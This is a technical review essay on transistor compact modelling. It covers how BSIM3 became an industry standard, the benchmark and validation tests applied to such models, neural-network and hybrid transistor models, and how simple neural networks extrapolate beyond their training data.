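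The difference between the two approaches is smaller than their names suggest. Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *BSIM-BULK106.2.0 MOSFET Compact Model Technical Manual*, describe a later Berkeley model that offers both. Its single-set option typically scales a parameter with length as

*P*(*L*) = *P* × [1 + *A* × (1/*L*ᵐ − 1/*R*ᵐ)],

where *R* is the length of a long reference transistor and *A* and *m* are fitted numbers. The bracket equals 1 when *L* = *R*, so an engineer can adjust *A* and *m* for short transistors without spoiling the fit to the long one. That is convenient, but a power law with a fitted exponent is still an empirical curve.

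### How BSIM3 became the standard

Several chipmakers and software companies formed the Compact Model Council to agree on shared models. It began work in December 1995 and had 23 members by 2001, including Intel, IBM and TSMC. *Standardization and Validation of Compact Models* (Brooks, Green and colleagues, 2002) describes its methods from the point of view of Texas Instruments, a member. The Council paid for turning research models into dependable products but did not fund research. It wanted a MOSFET model that scaled with length and width and had complete documentation, a documented extraction method and public source code.

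In the 1995 evaluation, the members considered the last two candidates technically comparable. They chose BSIM3 because its source code was in the public domain, so its selection is evidence that it was good enough, but not that it was more accurate than the other candidate.

Source code was a sensible basis for the choice. Engineers use a compact model's equations only through some company's program, and Brooks and colleagues say that simulator companies spent several person-months installing and checking each new model. Public code also let users repair the model after choosing it. Analog Devices contributed better equations for how easily electrons move through the channel, IBM and Infineon worked on the capacitances, and three simulator companies supplied functions that keep parameters within safe limits.

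During an evaluation, the Council asked each model's developers to extract its parameters. This kept a poor fit from making good equations look bad. It also meant that members saw each model at its best, with parameters an ordinary user might not have been able to find.

### Tests of a model's behaviour

The Council's test list included six benchmarks by Tsividis and Suyama, who had criticized existing models. In *MOSFET MODELING FOR ANALOG CIRCUIT CAD* (1994), they published tests that readers could easily run. They argued that most models then in use could not pass all of them, even for simple long transistors at room temperature, and attributed some of the trouble to nontechnical causes.

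Liu and colleagues tested BSIM3 with benchmarks from an earlier version of that work. One of their plots shows the transconductance divided by the current. Well below threshold, the current of a MOSFET grows as exp(*V*/*n*φ), where *V* is the gate voltage, φ is about 0.026 V at room temperature and *n* is somewhat more than 1. The ratio is then constant at 1/(*n*φ), which can't exceed about 39 per volt. Well above threshold, the current of a long transistor grows roughly as (*V* − *V*ₜ)², where *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage, and the ratio falls as 2/(*V* − *V*ₜ). In a good model, the ratio should move smoothly from the constant value to the falling curve.

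Plotting the ratio of transconductance to current reveals errors that a plot of the current alone would hide. In the Schichman-Hodges model, the current has no jump at threshold, but 0.01 V above threshold the ratio is 2/0.01, or 200 per volt, about five times the physical limit. Liu and colleagues plotted BSIM3's curves for two transistors 20 µm wide, one 5 µm long and the other 0.5 µm long, and the curves were smooth for both. The plots show that BSIM3's equations can pass the test, but not that they will pass with every set of parameters.

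Other tests on the Council's list calculate the transconductance and the output conductance (the change in current per volt of drain voltage) on a very fine grid of voltages. Suppose a model's current curve has a jump of 1 microampere at 1 milliampere. This 0.1 percent error is too small to see on a plot. It adds only 10 microsiemens to the calculated conductance if the grid points are 0.1 V apart, but 1,000 microsiemens if they are 1 millivolt apart, which may be many times the true value. An amplifier's gain depends on these conductances, so the jump can spoil a design.

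The Gummel symmetry test checks what happens when the source and drain exchange roles. The tester holds the gate and body at fixed voltages and sets the drain to +*x* and the source to −*x*. For a symmetrical transistor, the current *I* must satisfy *I*(−*x*) = −*I*(*x*). It must also be smooth at *x* = 0, which, combined with the symmetry, means its second derivative there must be zero.

The simple Schichman-Hodges equation passes. For small *x* it gives *I* = 2*kx*(*V*g − *V*ₜ), where *V*g is the gate voltage and *k* is a constant, and this is a straight line through zero. Engineers often multiply the equation by (1 + λ*U*), the same factor that tilts the flat part of the curves in the Curtice model. Simulators commonly exchange the two terminals when the drain voltage is negative, so *U* is always 2|*x*| and the current becomes

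*I* = 2*kx*(*V*g − *V*ₜ)(1 + 2λ|*x*|).

Changing the sign of *x* still reverses the current exactly. But the second derivative is now −8*k*λ(*V*g − *V*ₜ) just below zero and +8*k*λ(*V*g − *V*ₜ) just above it, so the model fails.

The failure affects predictions of distortion. When a small signal swings *x* back and forth across zero, a real symmetrical transistor produces a third harmonic (an unwanted signal at three times the frequency) that shrinks with the cube of the signal. The term in *x*|*x*| produces one that shrinks only with the square. Halving the signal therefore cuts the real harmonic to an eighth but the simulated one only to a quarter, so the simulator overestimates the distortion by a larger factor as the signal gets smaller.

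Later standard models also needed such repairs. The Council chose PSP as its new standard in December 2005. Three months later, Gildenblat and colleagues released a version with a revised treatment of channel-length modulation, the effect that (1 + λ*U*) represents. The revision was meant to improve the model's Gummel symmetry. In 2017, Agarwal and colleagues were still correcting negative output conductance in BSIM-BULK and a kink at zero drain voltage in one of the model's options.

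### Why the tests set no fit error

None of the Council's tests requires the model to match measurements within a given percentage. Brooks and colleagues say this is because a small overall error doesn't guarantee that the parameters describe the manufacturing process properly, and because the measurements are only a snapshot of a process that varies.

An average error can hide large errors at a few points. Suppose a model is wrong by 1 percent at 95 measured points and by 20 percent at the other five, which gives a root-mean-square error of 4.6 percent. A model that is wrong by 5 percent everywhere has a higher root-mean-square error, but it would be much better for a circuit that operates at those five points.

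The result also depends on how the engineer measures the error. A MOSFET's current can range from picoamperes to milliamperes. A model that gives 2 nanoamperes where the measurement is 1 is wrong by a factor of two, but its error in amperes is 10,000 times smaller than a 1 percent error at 1 milliampere. The current below threshold would have almost no effect on a fit that minimised the error in amperes. Gildenblat and colleagues therefore fit some parameters by minimising absolute errors and others, such as those for the current below threshold, by minimising relative errors.

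Fitting all the parameters at once can also distort them. Liu and colleagues say that such a fit may give the smallest average error, but it treats every parameter as a free number and can produce values that contradict their physical meaning. They prefer to find each parameter from the measurements where its effect dominates. For example, they first find the threshold voltage of a large transistor, then use shorter transistors for the short-channel effects. They expect the resulting curves to predict the transistors' behaviour better overall, though the fit may be worse at some voltages.

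Even a perfect fit has the snapshot problem. If threshold voltages vary by 20 millivolts between batches, a model that matches one transistor to within 1 millivolt mostly reproduces the peculiarities of that transistor's batch. Brooks and colleagues therefore call for statistical methods that describe the whole process.

These are good reasons not to rank models by one number, but accuracy still matters. Without a required level of accuracy, the Council's members had to look at the results and agree which differences were important.

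### Three stages of validation

Brooks and colleagues divide validation into three stages, with a different group responsible for each. In the first, the simulator company checks that it has installed the equations correctly. It runs the behaviour tests over a wide range of voltages, sizes and parameter values, and compares the results with those from the developers' own program. For BSIM3, Texas Instruments compared its results with those from Berkeley's SPICE3.

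A 2014 presentation on model code by the chipmaker Freescale listed bookkeeping mistakes, such as errors in converting micrometres to metres, as the most common kind of installation error. BSIM3 has a setting that tells the simulator which unit the bin coefficients use. If the simulator read the coefficients from the velocity example in metres, it would get an electron speed of about 6 × 10¹⁵ metres per second, some 20 million times the speed of light. Automated tests can catch such mistakes if they are run every time someone changes the code. By 2014, the Council had its own software for this, and Freescale supplied a resistor model called R3 with a specification of the tests to run.

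In the second stage, an engineer tests the parameter set after fitting it to measurements. This is necessary because the same equations can behave well with one parameter set and badly with another. Brooks and colleagues call parameter sets "notorious for causing simulation problems". The engineer runs the fitted model over a wide range of sizes, temperatures and voltages and looks for negative conductance, spikes and other behaviour that a real transistor would not show. Texas Instruments wrote its own program to do this.

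This stage can test a model far outside its data without new measurements, but it detects only physically implausible results. All three thresholds predicted for the 0.1 µm transistor, from 0.311 to 0.410 V, would pass. Safety limits can also hide a problem. After applying the size rules, PSP restricts most parameters to fixed ranges to prevent errors such as division by zero. A parameter that reaches its limit no longer follows the size rule, but the simulation continues.

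In the third stage, engineers build whole circuits, measure them and compare the results with simulations. Brooks and colleagues regard this as the true validation of a compact model. It is also the best test of convergence, since a real design contains many interacting transistors. The comparison has to allow for manufacturing variation and for the resistance and capacitance of the wiring and package, so a mismatch is hard to trace to the transistor model. Even so, it tests the model for its actual purpose, which McAndrew describes as giving designers complete, working models for every layout the process allows.

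### Three models on one process

By 2002, users could compare the standard model, BSIM3, with newer alternatives. In *Detailed Comparison of the SP2001, EKV, and BSIM3 Models*, Bendix fitted all three to the chipmaker LSI Logic's 0.13 µm manufacturing process. SP2001, the most physical of the three, used a fast approximation to calculate the voltage at the silicon surface from Poisson's equation. EKV was a compact Swiss model with few parameters. For each model, Bendix used one parameter set for all transistor sizes instead of dividing them into bins.

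| | EKV | SP2001 | BSIM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for steady currents | 22 | 33 | about 95 |
| Time to extract them | a few hours | two days | five days |
| Fit to measured currents | third | first | second |
| Transconductance-to-current ratio, taken at the source | best | correct | wrong shape |
| Capacitance curves | correct | correct | some shapes wrong, some values negative |

SP2001 fitted the currents better than BSIM3 with about a third as many parameters. Many of BSIM3's parameters had overlapping effects, which made them slow to extract. A ranking by error in the fitted currents would have put BSIM3 ahead of EKV, but EKV had the correct capacitances and the better transconductance ratio. However, the version of EKV that Bendix tested could not fit the transfer curves at low and high drain voltages at the same time.

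The ranking by fit deserves some caution because Bendix tested a single process and judged the fits from plots, without giving error figures. Bendix had also written several papers with Gildenblat, one of SP2001's developers, about the kind of equations that model uses. BSIM3's worst failures depend less on judgement. Its gate-to-body capacitance had completely the wrong shape and became negative. Its gate-to-source capacitance was wrong because of a single parameter, the gate doping, and Bendix acknowledged that other values could make the curves behave better.

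By then BSIM3 had been through the Council's tests and several years of corrections, and restrictions on its parameter values had removed many of the earlier problems, but Bendix could still get "wild results" from it. The Council had tested the equations with parameters the developers chose, whereas in this case another engineer had fitted the parameters to a newer process. The second stage of validation is meant to cover this situation.

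The next standard, PSP, used more physics but kept the bins. Penn State and Philips made it by combining SP with a Philips model. The first release after PSP was selected mainly addressed the Council's requirements, and the first change Gildenblat and colleagues list is a complete set of binning rules.

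## Neural networks as transistor models

The Curtice model, BSIM3 and PSP all start from handwritten equations. Engineers who modelled microwave transistors wanted to avoid writing equations, because new materials such as gallium nitride were developing faster than the equations for them. They first replaced the equations with a table of measurements, and later with a neural network fitted to the measurements. A network can fit the measurements very closely, but its formula contains no information about transistors, so its behaviour outside the measured range depends on what the modeller adds.

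### From formulas to tables to networks

According to Root, leading researchers can spend years on the equations of one detailed empirical model, and an expert may then need several days to extract its parameters for a transistor. The fit can still be poor if the functions are too simple, and changing the functions means changing the extraction procedure. A table avoids these problems, and the same measuring procedure works for transistors made of different materials.

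However, a table's interpolation rule can spoil predictions of distortion. Suppose the current is *f*(*V*) and the gate voltage swings by a small amount *a* on either side of *V*. To a good approximation, the third and fifth harmonics in the current have the sizes

*f*‴(*V*)*a*³/24 and *f*⁽⁵⁾(*V*)*a*⁵/1920,

where *f*‴ and *f*⁽⁵⁾ are the third and fifth derivatives. A common rule joins the measured points with cubic splines, which are pieces of cubic polynomials that meet smoothly. The fifth derivative of a cubic is zero. A signal that stays between two neighbouring points therefore produces no fifth harmonic in the simulation, whatever the real transistor does. Root compared a spline table and a neural network with measured distortion. At low power the table's high-order distortion was rough and unphysical, while the network's behaved correctly.

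A network made of hyperbolic tangents has derivatives of every order, but they aren't necessarily accurate. Novkin, Thomann and Amrouch warn in *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* (2026) that such a network can fit the current well and still have wavy, unstable derivatives.

Networks also don't need their data on a regular grid. An engineer applies voltages at a transistor's outer terminals, but resistance inside the device drops part of each voltage, so a regular grid of applied voltages becomes a distorted grid of internal ones. A network can be trained on these points directly, while a table needs them rearranged into a regular grid first.

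Neural networks also have an advantage in modeling the charge stored in the transistor, which determines how it responds to fast signals. Engineers measure capacitances, which are the derivatives of the charge with respect to the gate and drain voltages. To fill in a table of charges, they have to add up the capacitances along a path from one pair of voltages to another, and with imperfect data, different paths give different charges. A method called adjoint training fits the derivatives of a single network to all the measured capacitances at once. The network's output is then the charge, and it has only one value at each pair of voltages.

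### Root's case for measurement

Root's slogan for this approach is "the device knows best". The transistor already behaves correctly, so the modeller should use as much measured behaviour as possible and assume little about the form of the equations. Root recommends this when good measurements exist and no physical model is fast, robust and easy to fit. The measured transistor must also be typical of the others the factory makes.

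Root also argues that the traditional measurements of steady currents and small-signal responses are inadequate because they provide no direct evidence that a model, whether a neural network or a formula, will be right for large signals. Pulsed instruments extend the fitted range by applying a voltage for only 100 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds. A nonlinear vector network analyser goes further by driving the transistor with a large microwave signal and recording the complete voltage and current waveforms. Each measurement traces one loop through the possible voltages, and the engineer covers more voltages by changing the power, frequency, load and steady voltages. Root worked for Agilent, which sold both the analyser and the modelling software, so the company stood to benefit from this advice.

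Measuring a wider range of voltages is the most direct way to deal with extrapolation, but a transistor's current also depends on its temperature. A transistor is cooler during a short pulse than when it is held at the same voltages, so its current is different. A network that received only the voltages would have to give one current for both cases, somewhere between the two measurements. Root's neural model, NeuroFET, therefore also takes the transistor's temperature as an input, which it calculates from the surrounding temperature and the power the transistor dissipates.

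### Continuing a network beyond its data

Measurements cover a limited range of voltages, but the simulator may try voltages outside it. Far from its data, a network of hyperbolic tangents levels off and its slope approaches zero. Newton's method divides by the slope, so a nearly flat curve can put the next guess even further away.

Modellers therefore switch to another function at the edge of the data, which the program first has to locate. The measured gate and drain voltages rarely cover a rectangle, because the transistor would overheat at high current and high drain voltage. When a simulation reaches a point outside the measured region, the program can find the nearest point on the boundary and calculate the network's current and derivatives there. The outer function then starts from those values.

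In an invented example, the measurements stop at a drain voltage of 10 V. There the network gives 80 mA, a slope of 2 mA per volt and a second derivative of 1 mA per volt squared. One possible outer function is

*I* = *A* + *B* exp((*U* − 10)/*s*),

where *U* is the drain voltage. Matching the current requires *A* + *B* = 80, matching the slope requires *B*/*s* = 2, and matching the second derivative requires *B*/*s*² = 1. The solution is *s* = 2, *B* = 4 and *A* = 76. The table compares this function with a straight line that has the same current and slope at 10 V, and with a quadratic that also has the same second derivative.

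| Drain voltage | Straight line | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 V | 80 mA | 80 mA | 80 mA |
| 12 V | 84 mA | 86 mA | 87 mA |
| 14 V | 88 mA | 96 mA | 106 mA |
| 20 V | 100 mA | 150 mA | 670 mA |

The quadratic and the exponential join the network equally smoothly, but at 20 V they differ by more than a factor of four. The extrapolation is also sensitive to the second derivative, which is hard to estimate from noisy data. If that derivative were −1 instead of 1, the same three conditions would give a curve that levels off at 84 mA.

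Root's version also matches two derivatives at the boundary and grows roughly exponentially beyond it, which pushes the simulator's search back towards the data. Like the repaired cubic, it is well behaved outside the data but not accurate there.

Other modellers have tried to make the outer functions realistic. *Combined Genetic Programming and Neural Network Approaches to Electronic Modeling* uses equations from electronics outside the range of the data. Inside that range, it uses a formula found by genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate formulas. A small neural network then adjusts the outer equations to match the inner formula at the boundary. This makes the join smooth, but an error in the inner formula at the boundary also pulls the outer equations away from their correct values.

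*Knowledge-based Extrapolation of Neural Network Model for Transistor Modeling*, presented at the International Microwave Symposium, uses a plain neural network inside the measured region and two models based on knowledge of the device outside it. The current and its derivatives match at the boundary. The test device was a gallium nitride transistor with two gate fingers, each 250 micrometres (µm) wide. The paper reports "physically reasonable" predictions over a wide region outside the data. This describes the shape of the curves, which can be reasonable even if the values are wrong. Pulsed measurements from the outer region, kept out of the fitting, would show how large the errors are.

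### Networks fitted to a standard model

A modeller who gets training data from a simulator can generate more of it. *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization* describes networks trained on BSIM-CMG, Berkeley's standard model for transistors whose gate wraps around several sides of the channel. The intended operating range was −0.1 to 0.9 V, but the training data covered −0.2 to 1.0 V in steps of 5 millivolts. The margin helps the network learn the correct slopes near the ends of the operating range.

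The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons. The current is

*I* = *U* exp(*N*),

where *N* is the network's output. This makes the current exactly zero when the drain voltage *U* is zero, and gives it the right sign. The exponential helps the network cover very small and very large currents. Training penalised errors in the current and also in its first and second derivatives, which the simulator could supply exactly.

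With 16 neurons per layer, the average error was 0.06 percent for the delays of basic logic cells and 0.33 percent for their power. Across 12 complete circuits, the largest with more than 100,000 cells, the errors were at most 0.11 percent for delay and 0.76 percent for total power. Simulating the cell library took 7 minutes instead of 55.

The networks did well as a fast replacement for BSIM-CMG, but these tests didn't cover extrapolation. The test voltages lay between the training voltages, and all the circuits used supply voltages well inside the trained range. The reference values also came from BSIM-CMG, so the small errors show that the networks agree with BSIM-CMG, not that either model matches a manufactured transistor.

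Measured data are harder to use because they are noisy and don't include exact derivatives. Novkin and colleagues fitted a network to measurements of a ferroelectric transistor, a memory device whose gate contains a layer that stays polarised after a voltage pulse. To keep the derivatives smooth, they used spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, then multiplies them by a chosen constant. It limits how steep the network can be at any voltage, including voltages outside the data, but the predicted current can still be wrong.

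Novkin and colleagues tested their network on the same measurements they had used to train it. The remaining errors looked normally distributed, which they took as confirmation that the network had filtered out the noise and kept the transistor's true behaviour. This is weak evidence. One set of curves, taken after a 2.7 V pulse, did not line up with its neighbours, and the network smoothed the difference away. They attribute the mismatch to drift in the measurements, which is plausible, but the network would also have smoothed away a real irregularity. Repeating the measurement after a 2.7 V pulse would show whether the mismatch was drift.

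### A network inside a physical formula

Another approach keeps a physical equation and uses the network only for the part that the equation gets wrong. *PRISM-UDE* does this for 3-nanometre FinFETs, transistors whose channels are upright fins of silicon. Its equation for the current is

*I* = *W* × *Q* × (μ + *N*) × *E*,

where *W* is the width of the channel, *Q* the charge in it per unit area, μ the standard estimate of the electrons' mobility (how easily they move) and *E* the electric field along the channel. The network's output *N* corrects the mobility. *E* is zero when the drain voltage is zero, so the current is zero there whatever the network does.

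The data were 175 curves generated with BSIM models, covering gate and drain voltages from 0 to 0.7 V, five fin counts and temperatures from −40 to 125 °C. Training used 140 curves and testing used the other 35. On the test curves, the average relative error was 70.33 percent for the physical equation alone and 11.01 percent with the network. Genetic programming then replaced the network with a short formula, which had an error of 12.38 percent.

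The 35 held-out curves were selected at random from the same voltages, temperatures and fin counts as the fitted curves, so they tested the model only within its fitted range. The drop from 70 percent is an improvement on a deliberately simple starting equation, not on BSIM-CMG, whose output served as the correct answer.

A plain network did far worse in the same test. It gave a current of up to 38.6 mA at zero drain voltage, and its average relative error was about 20 million percent. Besides lacking the physical equation, the plain network was trained with an ordinary loss, which nearly ignores very small currents, while the hybrid model was trained on the logarithm of the current. When the hybrid model was trained with the ordinary loss, its error rose from 11 to 160 percent. Writing the current as *U* exp(*N*), as in the networks fitted to BSIM-CMG, also avoids the unwanted current at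 zero drain voltage without a full physical model.

*PRISM-UDE* also includes runs at up to 1.2 V. The simulator converged and the curves stayed smooth, but there were no correct currents to compare them with, and the paper accepts that these runs don't test accuracy. The final formula gives some reason to doubt it. The correction to the mobility is

√(μ² + 10⁻⁶) × [*U*/(1.2θ²) − ln(θ + 0.06499/(*V*/1.2 + 0.07219))],

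where *V* is the gate voltage and θ is the temperature divided by 300 kelvin. The first term in the brackets grows in proportion to the drain voltage without limit. With 0.7 V on the gate at room temperature, the correction adds about 49 percent to the mobility at a drain voltage of 0.7 V and about 91 percent at 1.2 V. Nothing in the data supports the second figure.

The model has a more serious problem just below the low end of the range. At room temperature, the formula is undefined for gate voltages between about −0.165 and −0.087 V because the expression inside its logarithm is negative. The model has safeguards for the drain voltage, the mobility and the current, but none limits the gate voltage. This didn't show up in the tests because the gate stayed between 0 and 1.2 V. Real circuits often overshoot slightly below zero, which is one reason the networks fitted to BSIM-CMG had training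 data down to −0.2 V. A simulator could also try −0.1 V while searching for a solution. The failure is in the fitted correction, so the physical equation around it can't prevent it.

### A conservation law in the training

Modellers can also put physics into the training instead of the formula. Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband (2026) did this in *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration*, then tested their network outside its fitted range. Their graph network was meant as a fast substitute for the detailed physical simulation of gallium nitride transistors with several fins. It passes information between neighbouring points on the simulation's mesh of small elements, and predicts the electric potential at every point and two related quantities that determine the electron and hole currents.

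The first network was trained on 200 simulated designs with one to five fins. Its training penalized wrong predictions, as usual, and also violations of current conservation, which requires that in a steady state the current flowing into any point inside the transistor equals the current flowing out. A second network was trained without the conservation penalty. Both were tested on 39 held-out designs with one to eight fins, of which those with six or more were outside the fitted range. The table gives the typical errors.

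| Quantity | Number of fins | With conservation penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum current | 1–5 | 14% | 7% |
| Maximum current | 6 | 38% | 53% |
| Maximum current | 8 (one design) | 4% | about 300% |
| Resistance when on | 1–5 | 16% | 24% |
| Transconductance | 1–5 | 14% | 68% |
| Threshold voltage | 1–8 | 0.14–0.29 V | no usable value |

The penalty clearly helped, both inside and outside the range. Without it, the predicted fields didn't conserve current well enough to give a threshold voltage for any design, even those with one to five fins. The evidence about extrapolation is weaker. At six fins, both errors are too large for most design work. The 4 percent error at eight fins, compared with 14 percent inside the range, comes from a single transistor and is probably partly due to luck.

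The extrapolation was also fairly mild. The other design choices, such as the fin width and the oxide thickness, stayed within their usual ranges. Popryho and colleagues rescaled the positions so that every fin had similar coordinates, and the network's prediction at a point depends only on points up to eight steps away in the mesh. For much of an eight-fin transistor, the network's inputs are therefore similar to those from the middle of a five-fin one. This makes the task easier than predicting a new kind of transistor, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two networks, since both had this advantage.

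The penalty made the predicted fields less accurate inside the range. Typical errors were 0.16 to 1.3 V with it and about 0.1 V without it. Popryho and colleagues also tested much larger transistors, and emphasise that at 38 fins the errors had grown only 2 to 12 times with the penalty, against 18 to 22 times without it. But the errors without the penalty started smaller and reached only roughly 2 V. With the penalty, a 1.3 V error that doubled would reach 2.6 V, so the penalty may not have made every field more accurate even at 38 fins. Popryho and colleagues point out that errors in unimportant parts of the transistor raise these averages, which would explain why the maximum current can still be more accurate with the penalty.

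This drawback may come partly from how Popryho and colleagues wrote the conservation law. The current between two mesh points depends on the area it flows through, but their penalty treats all areas as equal. Suppose a current density of 1 enters a point through an area of 2, and a density of 2 leaves through an area of 1. The currents balance, yet the penalty counts an imbalance of 1. On an irregular mesh, the penalty can therefore be nonzero even for the exact solution. It also assumes constant mobility and leaves out the creation and recombination of electrons and holes. Popryho and colleagues call it a soft regularizer, meaning that it encourages conservation during training but doesn't require it, and they gave it a small weight.

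Even an exact conservation law would leave much of a transistor's behavior undetermined. For example, a model that predicts zero current everywhere satisfies current conservation. The law rules out many wrong answers, but finding the right one still requires data.

### When added physics helps extrapolation

Physical knowledge is most reliable when it fixes the quantity that the model has to extrapolate. Root, Marcu and colleagues (2012), in *Nonlinear Device Modeling with Scalable X-parameters*, give an example with a behavioural model, which records how a transistor responds at its terminals without describing what happens inside. They list limited extrapolation as a weakness of such models, and the review *HEMT Modeling Techniques* calls their extrapolation poor. But physics gives the effect of width, because at the same internal voltages a transistor half as wide carries half the current.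 They measured a transistor with four gate fingers, each 60 µm wide, and used this rule to predict the behaviour of one with 30 µm fingers. They then measured the smaller transistor and concluded that the scaling worked. The model was fitted only to the larger transistor, so this tested it outside the fitted range.

The rule applies only to the inner part of the transistor. The resistance and capacitance of its connections scale differently, so Root and colleagues had to remove their effects, scale what remained and add the effects of the smaller device's connections. This required knowing the connections' resistance and capacitance for both sizes of device. If those values were wrong, the prediction would be wrong even with an exact rule.

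A correct principle can also go wrong when someone turns it into a formula. Novkin and colleagues had measurements only at positive drain voltages and assumed that the source and drain were interchangeable. They wrote the current as

*I* = *U* exp(*N*(|*U*|, *V*, *P*)),

where *V* is the voltage between gate and source and *P* describes the polarisation. Reversing *U* reverses the current but leaves its size unchanged. In a real symmetrical transistor the size changes as well, because the old drain now acts as the source and the gate voltage relative to it is different.

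The Schichman-Hodges model shows how large the error can be. Below saturation its current is *k*[(*V* − *V*ₜ)*U* − *U*²/2], where *V* is the gate voltage, *U* the drain voltage, *V*ₜ the threshold voltage and *k* a constant. With the gate 0.5 V above threshold, the current is 0.125*k* at a drain voltage of 0.5 V and −0.375*k* at −0.5 V. A formula that only reverses the current's sign gives −0.125*k* at −0.5 V, a third of the correct size. The error wouldn't affect the paper's simulations of reading the memory, because they keep the drain voltage positive. A simulator would avoid it by exchanging the terminals and recalculating the gate voltage before using the formula.

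Modellers can also use data from an older manufacturing process instead of imposing a law. *A novel methodology for neural compact modeling* (2022) starts from a network trained on plentiful data from an older process and adapts it to limited data from a new one. The adapted network accurately predicted gate-induced drain leakage, an unwanted current through a transistor that should be off, although the limited data from the new process didn't show it. This works if the effect is similar in the old and new transistors, but a new process can change it, and the modeller would need measurements from the new transistors to find out.

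## What simple neural networks do beyond their training data

Transistor modellers often switch from a neural network to another function at the edge of the measured range. Most other users of neural networks don't, so the network's own formula determines its output beyond the training data. For simple networks, the general shape of that output is often predictable, but its accuracy depends on the function that produced the data.

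### Straight lines and bends

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. A network with one input *x* and one layer of these units computes

*y* = *c* + Σₖ *v*ₖ max(0, *w*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ),

where training sets all the constants. Each unit is flat on one side of the point *x* = −*b*ₖ/*w*ₖ and a sloping line on the other, so it adds one bend to the curve there. Between bends the curve is straight, because a sum of straight lines is a straight line. A network with 12 units has at most 12 bends, and beyond the outermost bend it stays straight forever.

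Training moves the bends to where they reduce the error at the data points. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted 12-unit networks to *x*² between −3 and 3. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 raised the number of bends used only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, so the extra data mostly improved the bends' positions. Training measures no error past the last data point, so it doesn't tend to put bends there. A unit can still have a bend there by chance. If the unit outputs zero at every training point, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so its bend stays where its random starting values put it.

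At *x* = 3 the function *x*² has the value 9 and the slope 6, so a network that fits it closely continues roughly along the tangent, 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 this gives 27, but the true value is 36. The error is

*x*² − (6*x* − 9) = (*x* − 3)²,

which is 9 at *x* = 6, 49 at *x* = 10 and 729 at *x* = 30. More data between −3 and 3 would hardly help. The last piece of the fitted curve is closer to a chord than a tangent, and if it is *h* wide its slope is about 6 − *h*. A last piece 0.5 wide would give about 25.5 at *x* = 6. A finer fit brings that closer to 27, not to 36.

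Networks built from other units behave differently outside their training data. Rocha and colleagues also fitted *x*² with a network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends as the hyperbolic tangent does. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They then tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and rises on the other. A fit to *x*² usually needs some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right, and 14 of their 15 trained networks grew on both sides. At *x* = 200, one of them gave about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000.

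### A theorem for many inputs

When a network has several inputs, each ReLU unit bends the function along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A ray from the origin crosses each of these at most once, so the output of any finite network eventually follows a straight line along every ray, though possibly only very far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved how quickly this happens in one idealised case.

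Take a direction **v** and move out along it to the point *t***v**. The slope over a further step *h* is

[*f*(*t***v** + *h***v**) − *f*(*t***v**)] / *h*.

As *t* grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*. This rate comes from the offsets *b*. At *t***v**, a unit with weights **w** receives *t*(**w**·**v**) + *b*. For large *t*, the first term determines whether the unit is on, unless **w**·**v** is smaller in magnitude than about *b*/*t*. Only the few units in that range can still add a bend further out, and their share shrinks as 1/*t*.

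The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In that regime the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and training takes infinitesimally small steps. Training then amounts to regression on fixed features, which makes the result provable. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments.

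They trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, then fitted straight lines to the predictions along thousands of random directions outside the data. The share of the variation that the line explained, *R*², was always above 0.99. A curve can also score this high. Evenly spaced values of *x*² between 3 and 6 give an *R*² of 0.993, although the figure drops to 0.957 between 3 and 30. The networks' errors on curved functions are more convincing evidence that their predictions follow straight lines outside the data. There, the networks did badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has corners but is straight along every ray from the origin.

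A network can get even a linear target wrong. If every training input is positive, *y* = *x* and *y* = max(0, *x*) fit the data equally well, and a ReLU network, unlike ordinary linear regression, can produce the second function. Xu and colleagues proved that in the same idealised regime a network recovers a linear function of *d* inputs exactly from 2*d* examples, provided there is one in each of *d* perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction. A more practical version of the theorem requires many random examples from a connected region that reaches in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. In their experiments, errors were small when the data met this condition and much larger when some inputs were always positive, always negative or constant. Photographs in which camels appear only in deserts would also break the condition, because some combinations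 of features never occur.

### Other forms of continuation

*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the straight-line result to deeper networks, but its formulas leave out the offsets. Without offsets, doubling the input of a ReLU network always doubles its output, so the function is exactly straight along every ray from the origin, even within the range of the training data. The extension is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which have offsets, than it seems.

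Wu and colleagues mainly studied networks that multiply the outputs of their units together. Outside their training data, these networks continue as polynomials of degree at most the number of layers multiplied. With one input, two multiplied layers and no offsets, the network can only produce a multiple of *x*² on each side of zero, so examples at 1 and −1 are enough to recover *x*² everywhere. Wu and colleagues state a similar theorem for several inputs, which requires only examples in perpendicular directions and their opposites. Such examples can't be enough in general, because *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₁*x*₂ have the same values everywhere on the two axes but differ elsewhere.

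Polynomial continuation also has the same problem as the Curtice model, because a polynomial of the wrong degree can have larger errors than a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that a network with one layer of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic well, but a deeper network of these units, which produces a polynomial of higher degree, did not.

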